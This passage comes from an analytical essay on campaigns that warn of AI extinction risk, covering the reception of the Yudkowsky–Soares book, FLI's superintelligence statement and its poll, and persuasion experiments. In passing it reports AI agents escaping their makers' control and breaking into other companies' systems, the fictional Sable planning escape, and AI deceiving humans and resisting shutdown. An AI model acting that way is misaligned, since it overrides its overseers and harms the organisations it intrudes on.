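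The objection about missing evidence is strongest against the premise that humans would lose, which the book supports largely with comparisons to chess and human evolution. Nobody can test that premise without building the machine the book argues should be banned. Researchers can use existing systems to test the premises about training, however, and could weaken the argument considerably by showing that they can choose an AI's goals and confirm the result. A demand for direct evidence of extinction would rule out warnings about any catastrophe that can happen only once, but the lack of evidence does undermine the book's claim to near-certainty.

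Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". In *The Observer*, Ian Leslie was not convinced that superintelligence is imminent or that it would probably destroy humanity. His doubt about timing doesn't affect the book's claim about what would happen if superintelligence were built, but it matters a great deal to whether governments should stop development now.

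### Objections to the story and the halt

Alexander recommended the book to ordinary readers but disliked the Sable story. It depends on a new technique that makes an AI much smarter when it runs on more chips, and he thought the authors had introduced it to justify their expectation that one AI would suddenly become dangerous. He preferred *AI 2027*, a scenario he had worked on, in which companies gradually hand the economy to a misaligned AI because it makes them money. The twists in Sable's plan, such as stolen cryptocurrency and secret laboratories, gave skeptics more details to doubt.

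Defenders of the story answer that the new technique matters less than it seems. The book describes Sable's thoughts about escape as nothing new, because models had shown similar ones by 2024. That explains why Sable wants to escape, but not why no other company's AI interferes, which Alexander found hardest to accept.

On strategy, he complained that the book spent too long on how inspectors would control chips and too little on how to get rival governments to agree. The book asks politicians to signal that they would join a treaty if others did, and everyone else to talk, protest and vote. Levy considered these proposals even less likely than extinction by software. Grace Byron of *The Washington Post* found the instructions vague.

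On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* explains why the authors made such a large request openly. They write that some officials in Washington shared their concerns but could not act unless many more officials in the United States and abroad joined them, and that private diplomacy would not bring in that many. Alexander wondered whether the book might work because so many Americans already disliked AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs and cheating students.

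Collier objected that the proposed limits on chips could not be put into practice and would "tank the global economy" if they were. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, so few people outside the industry would notice the limit. Harms concedes that the world would miss out on the wealth the next generation of AI could have created, but argues that forgoing future gains is not the same as getting poorer. This reply gives too little weight to the companies and investors spending heavily in expectation of those gains, who would lose a lot of money in a sudden halt.

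In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the book "extremely readable" and its argument compelling but "fatally flawed". He thought the effort would do more good on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. That advice is sound if he is right about the flaw, but climate change isn't a reason to think AI is safe. Alexander's review complained about this form of argument, in which someone proves that one danger is real and treats another as refuted.

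### What the headlines carried

Alexander also considered the cynical view that books like this are a pretext for a media campaign that fixes "a paragraph or so of text" in the public mind. Most people who see coverage of a book read less than that, often only a headline, so headlines are a useful place to check which ideas reached the public.

The table below covers 13 pieces. Nine are reviews by Becker, Collier, Shariatmadari, Aron, Leslie, Whipple, Marcus, Levy and Wood. Two more are The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The last two are podcast interviews with Soares, one by Bateman and Soares for the Carnegie Endowment and the other, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The count excludes the book's title where it appears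 in a headline.

| Idea from the book | Headlines out of 13 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or some other word for doom | 11 | *The Times*: "AI — it's going to kill us all" |
| The condition that somebody builds it | 1 | The Argument: "If someone builds it, will everyone die?" |
| Development should stop | 1 | *The Spectator*: "Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence" |
| AI is "grown, not crafted" | 0 | |
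| The story of Sable | 0 | |

The 11 include headlines that mocked or denied the idea, such as *New Scientist*'s "No, AI isn't going to kill us all". The sample is small and hand-picked. A headline is too short to explain how training works, but it has room for an "if". Without one, the claim sounds like a prophecy about AI in general, and readers can't tell that the authors think people could avoid the outcome by not building the machine.

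The call for a halt was more prominent in news stories about the authors than in reviews. The Decoder mentioned a global shutdown in its headline, and The New York Times used the phrase "Shut It All Down" in the headline of its profile of Yudkowsky. The demand is newsworthy in itself, while reviewers have to judge the book.

Coverage that dropped the condition from its headline often restated it in the text, in a different form. The Argument wrote that life on Earth would end if companies succeeded in building AI smarter than humans at everything, but left out the words about current techniques. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced Soares's view with "If we keep going down the path we're on", which implies that another path exists. In their podcast description, Bateman and Soares softened the outcome to "could destroy all humans", but added a time frame, "in our lifetimes",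 and mentioned the proposal that countries unite to stop it.

Long reviews covered much more of the book. Collier discusses the condition, the "grown, not crafted" idea, the Sable story and the limits on chips. But her readers were willing to spend fifteen minutes on AI safety, and many of them probably knew the argument already.

In December 2025, MIRI wrote that core ideas such as "grown, not crafted" were "increasingly a part of the public discourse". MIRI was asking for donations at the time, so it had good reason to want this to be true. In 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gave almost the opposite impression when it introduced its interview, saying that people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world." Counting uses of "grown, not crafted" in broadcast transcripts before and after September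 2025 would help show whether that phrase spread.

The Sable story spread mainly through a 40-minute film that combined it with the book's main arguments. The film was made by AI in Context, the video channel of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why the filmmakers changed the plot. They cut the long set of mathematical problems and the repeated waves of the pandemic to save time. They also made Sable more like existing systems, because the book's version has abilities that today's best models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

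The second kind of change showed viewers a more familiar machine than readers saw, which partly addresses Alexander's complaint that the story relied on invented technology. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* also links viewers to several critiques, including the one by Barnett and colleagues.

### The authors' view after a year

On 16 September 2026, the anniversary of publication, Yudkowsky and Soares published their own assessment with Duncan Sabien. They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January, and offered 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Much of their review of the year covered developments in AI itself, including programs that could do hours of a programmer's work and incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their makers' control and broke into other companies' systems.

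Yudkowsky and Soares have an obvious interest in whether their book proves right, and the incidents support only part of it. They are evidence that AI systems can act on aims their makers didn't want. They are also the kind of early warning that Collier expected and thought people could learn from. Alexander says Yudkowsky and Soares think people would waste such warnings even if they got them. What companies and governments do next is therefore a better test of this disagreement than the incidents were.

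That autumn, MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun." It pointed to the incidents, a resignation at Anthropic, and calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Any of these could have started that conversation without the book.

A weaker form of the book's claim may have spread further than the original. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic online review, had already softened the title's prediction to "everyone (probably) dies." In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, Soares called everyone's death "the most likely outcome". He wrote that a slightly weaker view had gone mainstream among AI researchers: that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. That is far from near-certainty, and many researchers held similar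 views before the book came out. Hinton, whom Bensinger and colleagues quote, had already called 10 percent within 20 years a reasonable number.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, October 2026) reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. The book's much higher odds are compatible with this estimate because they assume that someone builds a superintelligence. If Soares gave a 60 percent chance that someone builds one within ten years, and a 95 percent chance that everyone then dies, the risk over the decade would be 57 percent. A treaty that cut the first number to 10 percent would cut the risk to under 10 percent, even if he was right about everything else.

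## The celebrity-signed statement on superintelligence of October 2025

Five weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, FLI published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. FLI attracted an even wider range of signatories than CAIS had with its 2023 statement, which proposed no policy, even though FLI's demand would stop the biggest AI companies from pursuing their declared goal.

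### The sentence and its signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep the technology under control.

In a short preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring health and prosperity. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists concerns that people might become economically obsolete and powerless, or lose their freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and that national security might suffer. The last concern on the list is "even potential human extinction". FLI also says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to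 superintelligence.

The number of signatures reported at launch varies with when reporters looked. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an AFP report published by SpaceDaily, gave more than 700. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, gave more than 1,000, and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* gave more than 1,300. Members of the public could also sign, and the total passed 30,000 within three days. The latest available count is 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

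### Who signed

The signatories could reach audiences that rarely listen to the same people:

| Group | Signatories | A reason one of them gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Russell: the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction |
| Royalty and entertainers | Prince Harry, Meghan, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Grimes | Fry: nobody could understand or control such a power |
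| Conservative media figures | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | None in FLI's launch release |
| Religious leaders and advisers | The evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti | Moore: building it would be "immoral" and unnecessary |
| Former officials | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Mary Robinson, Jon Wolfsthal | Robinson: it threatens "our common humanity" |
| Business figures | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak | None in FLI's launch release |

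Some of the signatories had taken part in earlier campaigns. Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, one of five Nobel laureates on the new list, had written the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking. Wozniak had signed the pause letter. Fry, Grimes, Bannon, Bengio and Wolfsthal had endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

FLI recruited conservatives on purpose. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, an Associated Press report, described Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. A week earlier the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.)

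### Why they could all sign it

The signatories didn't have to agree on what was wrong with superintelligence. FLI's launch release, reposted as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), includes their personal comments. Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, and wrote that this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. A chatbot could do all of that without outperforming anyone at science or strategy, so his description doesn't match the preamble's. Wolfsthal, who signed the same statement, wrote about a different kind of technology, one as lethal as humanity that might escape control.

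The signatories also gave up very little, since the prohibition would apply to a few companies and none of the celebrities had to stop using AI. The musician will.i.am, who embraces AI in his work, could sign without contradiction because the preamble is favorable to AI tools.

Every extra demand would have cost FLI some names. Suppose, for illustration, that each one drives away a fifth of the people who accepted the previous version. After five additions only about a third would be left. FLI kept the list long by leaving several matters open:

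- Who would impose the prohibition, and in which countries?
- What counts as developing superintelligence, when the same chips and methods also produce the tools FLI praises?
- How large a majority of scientists makes a "broad" consensus, and who chooses the scientists?
- Which public has to agree, and how would anyone measure its agreement?

Signatories could accept both conditions and still disagree about how long the prohibition should last. A signatory who expects scientists to solve the safety problem by 2035 has asked for a ten-year delay, while one who thinks they will never solve it has asked for a permanent ban. Supporters also disagreed about whether to call the proposal a ban. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the launch release that experts wanted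 to ban the race to superintelligence, and the campaign's page of ready-made social media posts, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, included an invitation to join experts "calling to ban the reckless development of superintelligence".

### Which names and harms led the news

Most news organizations led with the celebrities. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) had no names in its headline, but its short report mentioned only Harry, will.i.am and Bannon among the signatories. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* was an edited version of O'Brien's article. The Daily Beast unusually led with the scientists.

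| Report | People in the headline | Harm in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Prince Harry, Hinton | None |
| O'Brien (AP, as run by Fortune) | Prince Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Wozniak | AI "destroys the world" |
| CBS News | "Many big names" | None |
| Nolan (Fortune) | Prince Harry, Branson, Bannon, "AI godfathers" | AI surpasses human control |
| SpaceDaily (AFP) | "Celebrities, AI giants" | None |
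| Semafor | None | None |
| Gizmodo | Prince Harry, Bannon | None |
| The Daily Beast | "Godfathers of AI" | Human extinction |

Hinton is the only AI researcher named in any of these headlines. Five of the eight headlines report the unlikely alliance or the proposed ban without mentioning a danger.

Fortune and CBS ran different versions of the same AP article. In Fortune's headline, the signatories call for a ban before superintelligence "destroys the world". CBS's headline mentions no disaster and adds that they want the ban "for now", which reflects the fact that their demand was conditional. The AP's opening sentence refers to superintelligence "that threatens humanity", which CBS changed to superintelligence that the signatories "say could threaten humanity".

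Beyond their headlines, news articles differed in the harms they mentioned. O'Brien and Gizmodo quoted the preamble's whole list, from economic obsolescence to extinction. Nolan reported the threats to jobs, national security and civil liberties but not extinction, and Semafor named no specific harm. Journalists could choose from FLI's longer list, but they could not cover CAIS's 2023 statement without mentioning extinction, because that was its whole message.

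### The poll released with the statement

FLI commissioned a poll to show that superintelligence lacked the "public buy-in" its statement required. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a survey panel. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

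The interviewers asked about "superhuman AI" rather than "superintelligence". They described it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific discovery and the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations". They also told respondents that many AI researchers believe expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI rapidly, "potentially within months or even weeks", and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The answers therefore came from people who had just read a summary of the debate, which most Americans have not.

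Combining the pollster's figures with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and in Transformer's report gives this breakdown:

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30 percent |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34 percent |
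| "Ambiguous", in the pollster's term | 16 percent |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11 percent |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5 percent |
| Not sure or no answer | About 4 percent |

FLI added the first two rows and reported that 64 percent opposed development until superhuman AI was proven safe. That is a fair summary, though only 34 percent chose the answer closest to the statement, and nearly as many wanted something stricter. The question also included no downside to waiting, such as slower progress against disease, so respondents could ask for safety without giving anything up.

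In the launch release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He counted everyone except the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible", so his figure includes the undecided and the 11 percent who were happy to let companies go ahead as normal. FLI also described the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo, but someone who likes how companies build AI today could easily have picked "normal business processes". Together, the two groups that supported development were still a small minority, about 16 percent.

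The poll also does not show that people feared extinction most. Bryson Gillette asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said yes to extinction, and the same share said yes to AI becoming impossible to control. The lowest of the six, a transformation of human society and values, still got 61 percent. Because respondents agreed with every item at nearly the same rate, the results reveal little about which danger would have come to mind without a list.

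People who scored higher on a quiz about AI were more worried. Among high scorers, 79 percent called extinction a good reason not to proceed, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But the quiz partly tested whether people had heard the warnings, because respondents got points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. The gap therefore may not show that informed people agree with FLI.

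FLI acknowledged that more independent studies would be welcome. Its own poll can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind, because the interviews ended 17 days before the statement appeared.

### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports his argument that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign." The treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which includes chip limits and military strikes, supports his point. Beatrice Fihn, a signatory known for campaigning against nuclear weapons, might well refuse to sign such a treaty. Ball and Tegmark later debated the question on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates.

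FLI did define its main term, despite the charge of vagueness. Jeffrey Ladish, whom TheZvi quotes, pointed to the preamble and explained that it covers machines able to outthink humans in persuasion, hacking and politics as well as in math. This definition would help an inspector identify a finished superintelligence, but not decide whether a training run now under way will produce one. Russell replied that developers should have to show their product is safe, a rule that already applies in medicine. However, a drug company can test a new drug on a few volunteers, whereas a superintelligence that fails its first test might be impossible to switch off, so scientists would have to reach their consensus before the machine existed.

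Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called a prohibition a futile and potentially dangerous attempt to stop technological progress. Tegmark didn't expect the statement to stop anyone by itself. He told O'Brien that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but didn't expect any of them to sign, because he thought they felt too much pressure from rivals to stop on their own.

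Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not sign the October 2025 statement, although both had signed the CAIS statement, which required nothing of their companies. FLI still quoted their past warnings on the 2025 statement's website. Their absence fits Tegmark's explanation and the critics' suspicion of 2023 equally well.

The oldest objection to celebrity warnings is that the celebrities know little about AI. This applies to Prince Harry as much as it did to Hawking, but it matters less here because Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, so the public didn't have to rely on celebrities to judge whether superintelligence was dangerous. The statement's second condition is also public consent, on which a musician or a pastor is as entitled to an opinion as a computer scientist. Tegmark welcomed the broader participation, saying that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". But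 the celebrities' signatures don't show that scientists agree, and headlines gave more space to the celebrities than to the scientists.

### What became of it in 2026

FLI expanded the list of signatories into a broader political coalition. In March 2026 it helped organize *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Bannon and Beck signed again. The declaration repeats the October demand, with both conditions, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported. But it also covers many other subjects. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* counted 34 principles, including labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

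Very different groups accepted all 34 principles, which suggests that the alliance did not depend on a short text. Unions and churches may have had more reason to join over child safety and jobs than over superintelligence. FLI also spent $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in five states.

By September 2026, almost a year after the statement, some politicians were proposing to ban superintelligence. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such laws, reported in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to ban it in the UK and seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation with a similar aim. Miotti cited the October statement as a sign of growing momentum, but he attributed the lawmakers' alarm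 to an Anthropic engineer's resignation that month, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

Later that month, FLI asked for more immediate measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies can limit that work now, before anyone agrees on when a machine counts as superintelligent.

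## Experiments on whether such warnings change minds

Several researchers have measured the effect of a warning, which FLI's poll could not do, by questioning people before and after it or by giving it to some people and not to others. Most found that a warning makes people rate the danger of AI a little higher, at least for the next few minutes. None of their studies shows how much Musk's or Hawking's name added, and the best guide to that is research on advertising.

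### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizing the argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might grasp human values better because they learn from human text. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

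*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys taken before and after an event that about 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and 89 people could be matched across the two. The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and people chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

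Most of the audience did not move. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 percent | 0 percent | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
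| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 percent | 20 percent | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing at all. Nine of the 15 people in the first row moved up by about 20 points each, the width of one range in the middle of the scale. A change from 59 to 61 percent would count as 20 points, as would a change from 41 to 79.

Chance is a poor explanation for these results. If people were as likely to move down as up, all nine would move up only once in 512 tries. But only two of the self-described experts moved, so their row is weak evidence.

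The cause of the rise is less clear. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, such as people who heard a skeptic speak for an hour. Listeners answered the second survey right after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to give a higher number, and nobody surveyed them again a month later. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the unpersuaded were more likely to skip the second, the results from the 89 who answered both make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk about his book.

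Another weakness is that people rated their familiarity with the argument only after the event. A listener who found the argument surprising may have decided that she had known little about it. That would produce part of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey with a similar question. People who attend a talk about a book with this title are more worried than most, and the Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption can make a listener's answer higher than her overall estimate of the risk. For example, a listener who puts the risk at 70 percent without intervention and 10 percent with it, and thinks intervention is as likely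 as not, has an overall estimate of 40 percent but would correctly answer 70.

Kestin and Soares also asked people whether they agreed with CAIS's 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to grow and rose from 93 to 96 percent, but strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Confidence also rose, most of all among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It could also mean that an hour with a fluent speaker makes newcomers overconfident.

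### Headlines about extinction

Random assignment removes several of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines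 would differ in subject but not in style.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Bold figures remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
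| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the two researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

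The headlines raised the average rating of existential danger by 0.28 on a five-step scale, as if about one person in four had moved up a single step. That is a small change, but five headlines take only a minute or two to read. They also leave little room for the argument's four steps, so this is probably the effect of a warning without the argument behind it.

If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last four rows would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story makes a technology look dangerous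 in general. In the third experiment, every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Hoes and Gilardi noticed a flaw in their capability question. Respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, a wording that mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Someone who came away thinking that AI could in principle end humanity, but almost certainly wouldn't, might have given a higher rating.

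These experiments test only part of the critics' charge of distraction, because they measure individuals' concern and not legislatures' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

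### A warning that had no effect

An earlier experiment, reported in Obozintsev's (2018) University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, found almost nothing. The thesis first examined 64 stories about AI from three American newspapers and CNN. Forty-three presented AI as progress for society, and 21 as a Pandora's box that might get out of control. This matches the larger studies of news coverage, but Obozintsev and her second coder agreed on which stories fit the Pandora's box category only slightly more often than expected by chance.

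In March 2018 she gave 176 students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that reads emotions. One version described the benefits, one the dangers, one both and one neither. The students then answered questions about AI, including how worried they were that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race.

Reading about the dangers had no measurable effect on that worry, or on the students' fear of AI, their view of its safety or their other opinions about it. The only significant result was that students who had read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers made the article more credible. But she ran about three dozen tests, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

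The dangers in her article were mild: insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and employers might reprimand bored staff. It would be surprising if these made students fear for human survival. The groups were also small, with about 44 students each, so she could easily have missed an effect of the size that Hoes and Gilardi found. She also didn't check whether the students had read the article. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) addressed that last problem with quiz questions on its reading material, which included a "doomsday packet" containing an overview of catastrophic risks and an article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Because the packet combined the two, the effect of Hinton's name can't be separated from the effect of the arguments.

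Obozintsev also asked the students an open question about what they thought of when they heard or read about AI. Whichever version they had read, many wrote about machines taking over, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". She thought these associations might be so ingrained that another warning would add nothing. If so, a warning can fail because the audience is already afraid, though of something from a film. Ratings of danger alone would not reveal this, and neither the Harvard survey nor the Zurich experiments asked people to describe the disaster they had in mind.

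### Which wording, and whose voice

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 short messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

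They had expected this result because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They thought a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss it, because it reminds them of their own death. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how the book's title affects people's beliefs.

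Comparing messages shows only which ones people prefer. Suppose a message about jobs would get 10 percent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 8 percent. The extinction message would lose most of the comparisons but still work nearly as well. It might also be the only one that gets people to support a halt to superintelligence, since a person worried about her job might be satisfied with retraining.

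A warning's tone matters as well as its subject. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about existential risk raised perceived danger the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. This fits the reaction of Tom Whipple, who found the 2025 book credible but saw no way out. A reader like him may be frightened and still see no reason to back a treaty.

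There is less evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning. One online experiment tested claims about AI's effect on the environment and found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist made them. That result may not apply to celebrity warnings about superintelligence, since neither messenger was a celebrity and pollution is a much more familiar danger.

The closest thing to a test of famous names is a set of focus groups run in August 2026 by Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm. The first-round script mentioned Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The second-round script replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July. First-round participants treated the future dangers as conjecture, while those in the second round, most of whom had not heard of the incident, took the dangers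 much more seriously, and many were horrified.

Engagious changed two things at once, so the improvement may have come from adding the incident, from dropping three men whom some participants distrusted, or from both. Members of a focus group also influence one another. Still, the result suggests that a concrete event, which Musk and Hawking could not cite in 2014, can persuade people who dismiss a famous person's prediction.

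### When a famous name helps

Advertising researchers have studied celebrity endorsement for decades. A meta-analysis pooled 46 studies with 10,357 participants and found an average effect close to zero, though effects varied widely between cases.

Celebrity endorsements made people like a product somewhat more than no endorsement did. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the endorsement liked the product more than about 59 percent of people who did not. But celebrity endorsements did worse than quality seals or awards, and on average had no significant effect on what people knew about a product or whether they intended to buy it.

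The details of the endorsement made a large difference:

- **Fit.** Celebrities did better when they matched the product, as an athlete matches running shoes but not a guitar.
- **Familiarity.** They had more influence on people's attitudes to products they didn't already know.
- **Subtlety.** Celebrities who simply appeared with a product did better than those who said they endorsed it.

Compared with using no celebrity, a male actor who suited an unfamiliar product and merely appeared with it raised people's liking for it by 0.90 standard deviations, the best case the researchers calculated. In one of the worst cases, a female actor who didn't suit the product and openly recommended it lowered liking by 0.58 standard deviations.

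Liking a product such as shampoo is different from believing that AI could kill everyone, so these results apply only loosely to the warnings. They suggest that Musk had an easier task in 2014, when few people knew the argument, than Prince Harry had in 2025. Hinton fits the subject better than either. A joint statement by scientists may work more like a quality seal, which would give FLI a reason to put its researchers ahead of its celebrities. All the signatories also endorsed the statement openly, which the meta-analysis found to be the weaker method.

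According to one theory, endorsements work because people like to keep their attitudes consistent, so they warm to causes supported by people they like. They should also cool toward a cause if they dislike the person supporting it. Steve Bannon's praise could then win over some of his viewers and put off many of Whoopi Goldberg's, and her praise could do the reverse. A campaign that recruits both would therefore work best if each audience heard mostly from the person it likes.

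These experiments also do not measure what may be a celebrity's main contribution, attracting media coverage, because researchers show the advertisement to every participant whether or not a celebrity appears in it.

### Readers and viewers

How much a warning changes national opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves them:

change in the national mean = share of adults reached × average change among them

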